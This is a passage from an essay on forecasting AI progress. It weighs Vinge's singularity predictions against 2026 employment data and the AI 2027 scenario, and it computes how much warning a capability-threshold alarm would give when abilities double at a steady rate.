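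By late 2026, demand for hardware showed no sign of the Age of Failed Dreams, as technology firms were spending more on it than ever. A collapse in investment could still bring about something like Vinge's sequence. Evidence on technological unemployment, a symptom that would point the other way, is less clear. In 1998, Vinge specified that this unemployment must be persistent, and "not just job slots moving to new sectors".

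In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers by AI. But they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so a real change might well appear first in this group.

The gap does not yet meet Vinge's description. Young people who would once have become programmers may be working in other occupations, and he excluded that kind of movement. To match his symptom, the loss of work would have to last for years and reduce total employment, with too few new jobs appearing elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion could also produce a large effect on beginners in particular jobs, so the gap gives little reason to favor either their view or Vinge's.

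Unemployment may also rise only after AI research has been automated, too late for job statistics to serve as a warning. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander summarises a scenario in which AI substantially speeds up AI research in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Most employers would barely have had time to reorganise by then.

### How early an alarm has to sound

Measuring AI systems directly would give a better warning. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on a range of tests, into an early-warning system. It would show when agents have crossed the thresholds needed for large effects in particular fields. They describe this as awareness of the present, not prediction, and think forecasters argue so much about the future partly because they disagree about what is happening now.

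The moving-horizon formula gives a rough estimate of how much warning an alarm would provide. If a measured ability doubles every D months, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 1/M of a dangerous level, the warning time is D log₂ M months. The first row of the table uses a doubling time of four months, and the second uses one month, on the assumption that automated research has shortened it.

| Doubling time | Alarm at a tenth of the level | Alarm at a hundredth |
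|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 1 month | 3.3 months | 6.6 months |

A law that takes two years to pass would fit into only one of these four intervals. Planners can gain time by setting the alarm at a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms, or by agreeing in advance on what to do when it sounds. Agreeing in advance is probably easier, because nobody has to forecast the doubling time correctly.

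None of this helps much with a hard takeoff, which Vinge thought in 2005 might be beyond any rational planning. He compared its precursors to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. He suggested making a soft takeoff more likely by using computers to increase people's intelligence. He thought this might not slow the transition but could let researchers keep up with events and keep some control. He wanted the research done in public and its benefits shared widely, because a ban would not stop armies from doing it in secret.
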